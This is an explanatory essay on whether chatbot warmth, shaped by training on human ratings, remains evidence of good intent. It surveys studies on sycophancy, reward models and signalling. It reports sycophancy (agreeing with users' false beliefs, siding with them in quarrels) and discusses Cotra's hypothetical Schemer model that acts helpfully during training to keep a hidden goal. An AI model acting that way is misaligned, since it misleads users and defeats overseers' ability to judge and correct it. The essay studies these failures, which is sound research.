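# Training on human approval and the loss of warmth as evidence of intent in language models

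## How people read warmth, and how chatbots are trained on ratings

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that first learn to predict text and then become assistants through a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training depends on ratings. A rater (a paid annotator, a user, or another model) compares replies, and training makes the preferred kind more common. Many of the resulting assistants are friendly, encouraging and quick to sympathize. In a person, that manner is some evidence of good intentions. It is harder to say how far it is evidence of anything similar in a language model, because the same friendly sentence could come from a system that reliably serves its user or from one whose training only selected for sentences that score well.

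Warmth is the degree to which a reply leads people to infer friendly, well-meaning intent. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth in nearly the same way. Intent, for a language model, means whose interests its behavior reliably serves across situations, including those where no one is rating it. The term does not imply anything about inner experience. An observer could in principle check a model's intent by watching it in enough situations, but a user in one conversation sees only a few replies and has to rely on cues, which are observable features that people use to infer something they cannot observe.

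### Warmth as a judgment of intent

*Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) argues that people meeting a stranger have to judge the stranger's warmth, meaning whether the stranger has good or bad intentions, and competence, meaning whether the stranger can act on them. Warmth includes sincerity, helpfulness and morality as well as friendliness.

Fiske and colleagues also argue that people judge warmth before competence and give it more weight, because a stranger's aims matter more to survival than a stranger's skill. They cite an experiment in which people judged faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. These quick judgments matched unhurried ones more closely for trustworthiness than for competence. They also cite a 1946 study in which Solomon Asch gave undergraduates lists of a person's traits. An intelligent person came across as wise if the list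 also included "warm" and as sly if it included "cold".

According to their review, observers treat warm behavior as weak evidence of character, which fits badly with the picture of people as easily charmed. Because anyone can be nice when it benefits them, people attribute kind acts to the situation but unkind acts to character, and a single lapse can undo a warm impression. This suggests that chatbot users would be skeptical, since a chatbot's developer always has a commercial reason to make it pleasant. But if a chatbot is pleasant in every exchange, users never see the lapse that would correct their impression.

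McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine studies with 3,300 participants and found that people judge machines on warmth. When people wrote freely about systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and Netflix's recommender, about a tenth of what they wrote concerned warmth and slightly more concerned competence. In the later studies, the researchers measured warmth by combining ratings of "warm" and "well-intentioned", which is close to asking about intent directly. In the last study, 1,040 people played a game with an AI partner. Each player held ten tokens and could give any number away, and every token given was worth five to the other player. People who rated the partner as warmer gave more in the first round, while ratings of competence had no detectable association with giving. However, participants rated the partner after choosing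 how much to give, so the result is a correlation, and the choice may have influenced the rating.

McKee and colleagues told participants how closely the AI partner's rewards matched their own, and participants rated the better-aligned partners as warmer. These participants knew the system's incentives and judged its warmth from them, whereas a chatbot user sees warm words and guesses from them whose interests the system serves.

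The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. *The silicon service spectrum* reports that people perceive them mainly along the same two dimensions, warmth and competence. *From tools to thieves* (2025) draws on over 12,000 metaphors for AI, crowdsourced from a representative US sample. The warmth that people implicitly ascribed to AI rose 41% in a year, and such perceptions predicted trust. Experiments that vary a chatbot's tone directly find smaller effects than these results might suggest. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Going from minimal to medium warmth raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and going on to maximal warmth added nothing detectable. Going from minimal to medium competence raised trust by about two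 points.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that warmth did not increase trust. Their 407 participants read an expert recommendation about a flood-defense budget and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. Some of the assistants opened by praising the question and used emojis throughout the answer. Participants rated these assistants as warmer than the neutral ones but trusted them no more. When the assistants made no reference to the participant's background, the warm one was less persuasive than the neutral one by about seven points on a 100-point scale. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may already have been warm enough, since its average warmth rating was above the midpoint of the scale. That would fit the plateau that Kadambi and colleagues found, and it suggests that people penalize coldness in a chatbot more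 than they reward extra warmth.

Trust is also broader than perceived intent, since a person can believe that a chatbot means well and still doubt its answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer to measuring perceived intent, because its regressions separate moral trust from trust in an AI's performance. Replies that took the user's side raised moral trust by 0.59 points and performance trust by 0.46. A more human-like style raised moral trust by 0.39 points and had no significant effect on performance trust. These results fit the idea that manner affects beliefs about good intent in particular, although taking someone's side goes further than using a friendly tone.

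### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to score highly on a reward model fitted to human preferences. It starts from a base policy, the model's probability distribution over replies to a given prompt before this optimization. Developers sample several different replies from the base policy, and a rater picks the better of two. They collect comparisons rather than scores out of ten partly because raters use numerical scales differently, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

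The next step turns the comparisons into a score. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give in this form:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

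The chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between the replies' scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

If two replies give the same information and help equally, but raters choose the friendlier one 60% of the time, the formula scores the friendlier reply higher by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. A more accurate reply that won 60% of its comparisons against a less accurate one would have the same lead. The comparisons record only which reply won, not why, so the reward model combines everything that influenced the raters into one number.

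Then comes the optimization. Shapira and colleagues write the goal, for each prompt, as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy. The first term is the average reward of the new policy's replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the new policy puts more weight on replies that the base policy would rarely have given. A small $\beta$ makes the penalty heavy and keeps the model near the base policy, while a large $\beta$ allows it to move further away to increase reward. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only trustworthy on replies that resemble those raters saw, and a policy that strays far from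 them can produce badly written text that still gets a high score.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-$N$ selection, the base policy produces $N$ replies to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ has a similar effect to increasing $\beta$.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so another language model can do the judging. It receives the prompt, two replies and written instructions about what makes a reply better, and it picks one. These choices can replace human comparisons in the reward model's training data, or the judge's scores can serve directly as the reward. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o for a related task, grading answers during evaluation, and checked its grades against those of human annotators. Replacing the people does not by itself remove a bias toward warmth, because the judge model is trained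 on human writing and often on earlier human ratings, and its instructions may explicitly ask for friendliness.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the failure that researchers most often connect with this kind of training. A sycophantic model agrees with, validates or praises the user when it should correct or disagree with them. Some authors use the word more narrowly. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief that the user's message states or implies, which lets them measure sycophancy as a rate over a set of such messages. They note that wider uses also cover emotional validation, excessive praise and avoiding pushback.

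Sycophancy and warmth are different properties of a reply. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a test question that asks for the capital of France and adds that the user thinks it is London. A reply can correct this mistake kindly or agree with it curtly. Sycophancy matters to the question of intent because a sycophantic reply can please its reader while failing to serve that reader's interests, and a researcher can check the failure against a known answer.

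### The argument in four premises

The case against reading a chatbot's warmth as a sign of good intent runs as follows.

1. People infer good intent from warmth.
2. Ratings reward perceived warmth beyond the help it accompanies.
3. Optimizing such ratings raises a model's warmth whether or not its intent improves.
4. Nothing else in training restores the link between warmth and intent.

A trained model's warmth is therefore weak evidence of how it will act when nobody is scoring warmth. Decoupling is the name for this weakening, loss or reversal of the statistical link between warmth and intent.

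People's tendency to infer intent from warmth helps explain why raters might favor warm replies, since raters form impressions like anyone else. It also explains why decoupling warmth from intent would matter, because users who inferred nothing from a warm tone could not be misled by it. But decoupling could occur in the model even if users were perfectly skeptical, so the modest effects that Kadambi and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues measured bear more on how much harm it would do than on whether it happens.

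The second premise needs the words "beyond the help it accompanies" because raters might prefer warm replies only when they are more useful. In that case, the reward would track usefulness, and warmth would be a by-product. The premise is the empirical claim that raters still tend to prefer the warmer of two equally useful replies.

The third premise depends on the optimization step. Shapira and colleagues prove that when a feature is overrepresented among the base policy's high-reward replies, optimization makes it more common. They work out the result for sycophancy, but the proof applies to any measurable feature of a reply, including warmth. The premise is consistent with intent improving in the same training run, but the rise in warmth does not depend on that improvement, because the reward is attached to replies in rated conversations and the formula does not include conduct elsewhere.

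The last of the four claims, that nothing else in training restores the link between warmth and intent, is the most vulnerable, since a single working mechanism would refute it. Some parts of post-training reward things that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. These rewards encourage correct work, but a unit test does not measure whether a model treats people well.

Opponents of this argument can accept the first three premises and reject this one. They hold that training one trait also changes other behavior. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which a warm way of talking goes together with particular ways of treating people. Training that raises warmth may therefore strengthen the whole Assistant persona, the character the model enacts when it replies as an assistant, and change its conduct in situations that no rater looked at. On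 this view, character training, which is post-training meant to give that persona chosen traits such as curiosity or warmth, would change much more than tone.

Warmth can regain its value as evidence, though, only if the behavior that changes with it changes in the user's favor. Training on human writing may not produce that result. Ibrahim and colleagues start from research on how people soften hard truths and avoid contradiction to protect a relationship, and they hypothesize that warm phrasing in the training text occurs alongside those habits. A model trained to be warmer could then also become reluctant to say that something is wrong.

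## What it means for warmth to come apart from intent

To find out whether a model's warmth still reflects its intent, researchers have to judge the intent separately from the model's manner, by working out who benefits from what it does. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to compare two insurance policies, and the company running the chatbot earns a commission on the worse one. Which policy the chatbot recommends is evidence of whose interests it serves. So is how it behaves when it writes code that nobody will read, or summarizes a contract for a user who will never check the original.

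A well-meaning model is one that reliably serves the people it deals with in situations like these as well as in rated conversations.

### The objection that language models have no intent

Many philosophers doubt that a language model can intend anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window", which could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that the speaker's intention settles which. If a woman mistakes a cricket bat for an animal and says the sentence, she has said something false, even if all her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat. They extend the argument to language in general and hold that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires. On this view, a chatbot that produces the words "I'm glad you told me" has not literally said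 anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more mildly that there is no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality people attribute to them.

Even if this is right, chatbots can still treat people well or badly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a language model's outputs. Some models will then be more reliable than others at producing helpful outputs, which is all the functional definition of intent requires. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers similarly describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has these if its behavior can be interpreted as showing the belief or desire. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that he is stipulating how to use a word and leaving open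 whether models have beliefs in the full sense.

A more common version of the objection is that a language model only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and to ignore later training for other objectives.

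The objection is stronger as an empirical worry. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two philosophical traditions, dispositionalism and interpretationism, that attribute beliefs and desires according to how an agent is disposed to act. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat dispositions to act as one of two things to examine. A model whose conduct changed with every rewording of a request would have no stable disposition. It would therefore have no intent, even in the functional sense, and its warmth could not be evidence of good intent.

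Researchers can test for such patterns without looking inside the model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that asks, roughly, whether an agent would still have reason to act if an outcome were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. She would stop if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

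Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, applied a version of this test to language models. They gave models multiple-choice questions, such as how to help a user with a headache. Then they repeated each question with the outcome already secured. In the headache example, the user had already taken a painkiller. A model scored if it chose a helpful option the first time and a different helpful option the second. Larger models and models with post-training tended to score higher, and several models, including GPT-4, came close to a perfect score.

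The same method could in principle help identify what a model's warmth is for. A researcher could tell a model that is praising a user's essay that the user has already submitted a top rating, and see whether the praise fades. But a high score on multiple-choice questions is limited evidence of intent in the sense used here, because the questions resemble those that raters see. The test identifies the aim of particular acts, whereas intent concerns whose interests those acts serve across all situations.

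### Warm replies and warm models

Warmth could be a good sign in two senses. A model's warm replies might serve the user better than its plain replies, or a model with a warm manner might have better intentions than a model with a plain one. One of these can be true when the other is false.

| | Share of replies that are warm | Warm replies that serve the user | Plain replies that serve the user | All replies that serve the user |
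|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Model B | 10% | 95% | 90% | 90.5% |

In each model, warm replies serve users more often than plain ones. But model A, which is much warmer, serves its users far less often than the other model. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a reply, and thinks each equally likely, should therefore prefer a plain reply, because it has an 86% chance of serving them, compared with 63.5% for a warm one.

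Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer from a chatbot they already use needs evidence comparing that model's warm replies with its plain ones. A hospital choosing between chatbots needs evidence comparing warm models with plain ones, as does anyone who takes a friendly manner as a reason to trust a system with their medical records or bank account. Evidence about one comparison does not settle the other. For example, an experiment that finds a model's warm replies less accurate than its plain ones does not show that warm models have worse intentions. Training on human ratings first changes the mix of replies within a single model.

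### What warmth is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the value of warmth as evidence about a model. Write $G$ for a well-meaning model, $\bar{G}$ for any other, and $W$ for a warm manner:

$$\frac{P(G \mid W)}{P(\bar{G} \mid W)} \;=\; \frac{P(W \mid G)}{P(W \mid \bar{G})} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\bar{G})}$$

The odds that a warm model is well-meaning equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of how often well-meaning models are warm to how often others are. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of well-meaning models and 40% of others sound warm. The ratio is 2, so someone who starts with even odds should move to two to one, or about 67%. If training raises the figures to 99% and 97%, the ratio falls to about 1.02, and the same person should move from 50% to only about 50.5%.

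In this example, a plain manner is equally strong evidence of intent before and after training. Before training, 20% of well-meaning speakers and 60% of others sound plain, so hearing a plain manner lowers the chance that a speaker means well from 50% to 25%. After training, the figures are 1% and 3%, and the chance still falls to 25%. But plain speakers become much rarer, falling from 40% of all speakers to 2%. The example illustrates a finding from research on human warmth, that a single cold lapse is more revealing than many kind acts, but training removes most of these lapses.

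The figures also don't imply that most warm models are ill-disposed. If developers also improved their models so that 70% were well-meaning, a warm model would have about a 70% chance of being well-meaning. A user could reasonably trust it based on what they knew about models in general, but its warmth would have added less than half a percentage point to that chance.

Warmth can lose its value as a sign of good intent in three ways, and they call for different responses.

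Nearly every model is warm, whatever its intent, so a user can't infer a model's intent from its warmth. That requires other evidence, such as independent tests of how the model behaves.

**Warmth counts against good intent** if well-meaning models are warm less often than others, perhaps because they sometimes drop the friendly tone to deliver bad news plainly. If 90% of well-meaning models and 99% of others were warm, a warm manner would lower the probability of good intent from 50% to about 48%. The drop is small because warmth is common in both groups. A plain manner would be much stronger evidence, because 10% of well-meaning models would show it but only 1% of others. It would raise the probability of good intent from 50% to about 91%.

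**The link holds only in the situations that were rated.** In this case, warm models treat people better than plain ones do in the kinds of conversation that raters scored, but not elsewhere, such as in a long programming task that no person reads. The framework of Ward and colleagues can describe this possibility because it defines a trait only relative to a set of inputs, so a model can be consistently truthful on one set and not on another. The researchers found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed steady over an interaction in some contexts, but mirrored the model's own earlier behavior in others. This kind of failure is the hardest to notice because people mostly form their impression of a chatbot in conversations where the link still holds.

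### When a signal is worth gaming

In economics, *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models how a signal loses value when people are rewarded for sending it. Agents differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the action higher. Observers see only the final action, which depends on both. As the stakes rise, they learn more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

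A follow-up by Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, writes the mixture as

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here $x$ is the action that observers see, $\eta$ is the natural action and $\gamma$ is gaming ability. The decision-maker puts weight $\beta$ on the observed action, and $m$ is how easy or worthwhile it is to manipulate that action. In the simplest case, where $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated and vary equally, the observed action can explain a share $1/(1+m^2\beta^2)$ of the variation in the natural action. This share is 100% when there is no incentive to manipulate, 50% when $m\beta$ is 1 and 10% when $m\beta$ is 3.

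The loss depends on agents differing in gaming ability. If everyone inflated the action by the same amount, an observer could subtract that amount and recover the truth. The signal can also reverse if gaming ability and quality are negatively correlated. Frankel and Kartik give the example of online sellers who buy fake reviews and may also cut corners on their products. With a correlation of −0.5 and equal variation, their formula for the covariance of $x$ and $\eta$ becomes $1 - 0.5\,m\beta$. When $m\beta$ exceeds 2, the covariance is negative and better reviews indicate worse products.

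To apply this to chatbots, let $x$ be the warmth that users see, $\eta$ the warmth a language model would have had if ratings had not rewarded it, and $\gamma$ how much a given developer's training inflates it. As in the economic model, if developers optimize against ratings to different degrees, a user cannot tell how much of the warmth was there before and how much the reward added. Warmth can also become less informative in a way the economic model leaves out. The signal in that model can rise without limit, but in the Bayes example nearly every language model reaches the top of the scale, so the differences between them disappear even if training affects them all alike.

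The analogy fails in other ways too. The economists' agents know how observers will use the action, and they choose it even though they must give something up to do so. The developer is the closest thing to such a strategic agent, since a language model need not choose anything: training directly adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

A decision-maker who notices that a signal is being manipulated gives it less weight, which reduces the incentive to manipulate it. In one worked example from Frankel and Kartik, a naive decision-maker uses a weight of 1, while one who keeps re-estimating settles at about 0.68. If re-estimating leads to a positive weight, the signal still has some positive value. Raters who choose the friendlier reply without allowing for the effect of training resemble the naive decision-maker, so they do nothing to prevent the signal's value from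 turning negative.

The most important difference is that training a language model to be warmer might also change its natural action, which here is how it treats people. In the follow-up paper, manipulation is pure gaming and changes only what observers see. Because the economic model excludes that possibility, it cannot be used to refute the view that character training changes conduct. Frankel and Kartik also note that a signal can remain fully informative if better types can send it more easily. Warm wording takes a language model almost no effort to produce, but if training made well-meaning models warm more easily than others, warmth would still be evidence of intent for the same reason.

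### Three motives that earn the same ratings

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a related worry about what kind of model a training process would find. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Others are Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes and behave well until they have it. The child can ask candidates to explain their plans or give each a trial period, but a capable Sycophant or Schemer can pass these tests as well as a Saint can.

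The child stands for human raters, and the hiring process stands for training. A Saint model does well because it has the goals its developers wanted. A Sycophant model pursues approval itself, so it might hide bad news from its raters. A Schemer model picks up some other goal early in training, later realizes that it is being trained, and acts helpfully so that training will not remove that goal. All three could earn the same ratings. If ratings reward warmth and all three motives produce it equally often, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 for any two of them, and warmth cannot distinguish them.

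Cotra reports the objection that this picture is too anthropomorphic. Some researchers expect advanced models to act from habit or within narrow limits, without long-term goals. The distinction can still be drawn between three patterns of behavior: doing what serves the user in all situations, doing what earns high ratings even when that conflicts with the user's interests, and doing what earns high ratings only under supervision. A model could follow any of these patterns without having plans or desires.

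The harder objection is that the three motives may not be equally likely, even though they fit the same ratings. Optimists expect something close to a Saint to be the easiest result for training to produce. Cotra compares this to training a network on pictures of red objects that all have the same shape. Either color or shape would explain the labels, but networks usually learn the color. Which motive is easier to learn is an empirical question, and we can't settle it with the ratings because all three motives fit them. But even if training never produces Schemers, warmth isn't evidence of intent if it produces both Saints and Sycophants and they are equally warm.

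### Familiar cases and neighboring faults

A doctor who takes a course in bedside manner becomes warmer without necessarily caring more about patients. If every doctor takes the course, warmth no longer helps patients pick out the caring ones. Patients can still have good reasons to trust doctors, such as licensing and the threat of losing a license, but these do not depend on manner. Warmth may also do some good directly, if a patient who feels at ease mentions a symptom they would otherwise have hidden. One doctor's warm consultations could therefore be better than the same doctor's brusque ones, even though warmth no longer separates good doctors from bad.

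In a call center where every employee reads "I'm so sorry to hear that" from a script, caring and indifferent employees are equally likely to say it. The sentence is evidence only about the company's script. If the script becomes especially warm when a customer tries to cancel, the warmth counts against the company's good intent.

A model might answer curtly, refuse to flatter, flag the risky clause in a contract and do careful work when nobody checks it. By the functional definition it is well-meaning, but a user who still judged intent by warmth would underrate it. Manner is sometimes part of serving someone, though. If the model is curt with a person in distress and they stop asking for help they need, it has failed to serve their interests.

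None of these cases requires a lie, which Ward and colleagues note is traditionally defined as including an intention to deceive. Decoupling concerns how warmth and intent vary together across many models or replies, so it can occur even when every sentence is true and nobody means to mislead. For example, the call-center employee who reads the scripted apology may actually be sorry.

Sycophancy, unlike the decoupling of warmth from intent, is a fault in a particular reply. A warm model could correct every false belief its users express and still steer them toward the insurance policy that earns its operator a commission. Its warmth would mislead them about its intent even though it never agreed with a mistake.

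## Do raters reward warmth?

The argument's second premise is that raters score replies higher for seeming warm, even when the warmth doesn't make them more helpful. Few researchers have tested this directly. Most have instead asked whether people prefer replies that agree with them.

Suppose a user writes that they feel humiliated after failing a driving test, and mistakenly adds that examiners have a daily quota of people to fail. A reply could take a friendly tone, validate the user's feelings by saying that most people would be upset, or agree about the quota. Any of these can raise the reply's warmth, because any of them might lead the user to think that the chatbot means well. Sympathy may be part of what the user needs, so a rater who rewards it may be rewarding help. But agreeing about the quota leaves the user with a false belief and less reason to practice, so a rater who rewards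 that is rewarding warmth that doesn't help the user.

### Early evidence that ratings favor agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. The researchers described each reply by features, such as whether it was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed a reply's odds of being chosen when the other features were equal. Replies that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences were somewhat more likely to be chosen. Matching the user remained one of the best predictors when the researchers varied the analysis.

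Truthful replies also had an advantage, so these raters cared about accuracy. But when a user is wrong, a reply cannot both match the user's belief and be truthful. Which reply the rater prefers then depends on which advantage is larger and on what the rater knows. A rater who believes that driving examiners have a quota will see the reply that confirms it as the truthful one.

This finding became a common explanation for sycophancy: people like agreement, so training on their ratings produces models that agree. But a preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, and a single regression on one dataset doesn't show how much of the preference came from those cases.

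### Agreement that was right and agreement that was wrong

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, measured agreeability separately from inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needed correcting. They used a language model to classify each claim in a user's message as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, among other categories. The model also rated each reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, and flagged inappropriate agreement. In two checks against human judgments, it matched people on about 92% and 93% of items.

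They applied the grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers play the part of a user. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between replies that usually come from different models. In Community Alignment, which was built to study diverse values, annotators in five countries choose among four replies. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

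| Results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
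| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, which keeps the gap small. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 59% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36, some of which may be due to the more agreeable replies being more helpful.

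Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as on valid factual claims. Preferred replies were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Part of raters' apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a reasonable dislike of needless correction.

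But the largest gap in the table is in Chatbot Arena for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate. For instance, when a user described a quarrel in a way that the grader judged to be wrong, voters strongly favored the reply that went along with it. The same kind of claim gave a small negative gap in Community Alignment. The researchers suggest that the contrast may come from how people were asked to judge, since a Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick the reply they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values.

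As the stakes of being wrong rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. These results don't show that people prefer agreement on trivial matters and correction on serious ones, or the reverse.

The data also provide less direct evidence about the validation of feelings. The researchers classed claims about a person's own experience, such as having been yelled at by a boss, as unverifiable. They also recorded whether the user seemed open to disagreement, and classed users who were defensive, emotionally charged or looking for validation as having low openness. When these users made unverifiable claims, the gap was 17.2 points in Chatbot Arena, 5.6 in HH-RLHF and −1.4 in Community Alignment. Many of them probably deserved sympathy, so the positive gaps may partly reflect raters rewarding good replies.

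Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and colleagues defined social sycophancy in an earlier benchmark, ELEPHANT, as excessive validation of the self-image a user wants to have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that ELEPHANT found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four preference datasets. Both studies found a real but modest average effect.

The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three models as graders, any two agreed on which reply was more validating, or that the replies tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. But all three found a positive gap in every dataset, and random grading errors would tend to shrink a gap rather than create one.

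None of these figures measures tone. The agreeability scale records only how much a reply agrees with a claim, so a curt confirmation scores higher than a gentle correction.

### When another model does the rating

A developer can ask for warmth in a judge model's instructions, or rubric, without meaning to ask for agreement. To test what happens then, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, from about 3,600 that appear in real conversations with AI. They then asked the language model Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write a rubric for each one.

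Several rubrics still rewarded deference to the user. The supportiveness rubric favored replies that validated the user's views and penalized those that challenged them. The social harmony rubric instructed the judge to favor replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The empathy rubric was closer to warmth in the ordinary sense, rewarding replies that validated the user's feelings and penalizing cold or dismissive ones.

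For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that emphasized the value and another with a judge that favored its opposite. At each training step, the model wrote several replies to a prompt, the judge scored them, and the training algorithm made the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested every copy on about 3,300 messages containing claims that a model should not simply endorse.

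Copies agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average when they were trained to emphasize a value, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The copy trained to emphasize the value had the higher rate in all 20 pairs. The difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at almost 6 points.

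Training with a neutrally instructed judge produced a rate of inappropriate agreement of 37.89%. Emphasizing the values added only about 2 points, and the rest of the difference came from the copies trained toward the opposite values. Of the 20 opposite values, only the opposite of empathy failed to bring inappropriate agreement below the neutral rate. On this evidence, making a model colder might not make it more candid.

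The researchers chose the 20 values because they expected them to cause this problem. In an earlier screening, they gave a model 20 scenarios and asked which reply a judge who strongly prioritized a given value would prefer. They kept values for which it usually picked the sycophantic reply. When they repeated the training with 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. They also used only one small model and one training method. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can reward deference and that a model can learn deference from it, but it doesn't show how often developers write such rubrics or how large the effect is in commercial systems.

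It does show how the premise could be true even if people didn't like flattery. A human rater who wants a supportive reply can judge case by case when support requires disagreement, but a rubric that defines support as validation leaves no room for that judgment.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examined people who receive such replies, in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict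 from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either endorse or condemn their actions.

Participants rated the replies that took their side as better, by 0.64 points in the first experiment, 0.90 in the second and 0.46 in the live chat, on seven-point scales. After the live chat, participants also trusted the endorsing model more than the condemning one and were 13% more inclined to come back to it with similar questions.

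The same endorsing replies made participants more convinced that they were right, and participants said they were less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. If good advice helps people see their own mistakes, these participants gave higher ratings to worse advice.

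Participants in the 2025 preprint also seem not to have noticed the flattery, so most had no reason to discount it. The share who described the AI as objective or unbiased in their written comments was 7% for the endorsing model and 8% for the critical one, which was not a significant difference.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. They had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, participants who didn't get the endorsing model got one instructed to treat their behavior as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the details. The researchers had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some of them may have behaved reasonably and been right to dislike the condemnation. The experiments with imagined disputes are less affected by this problem, because the forum had already reached a verdict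 on those disputes, and they found at least as large a difference in quality ratings.

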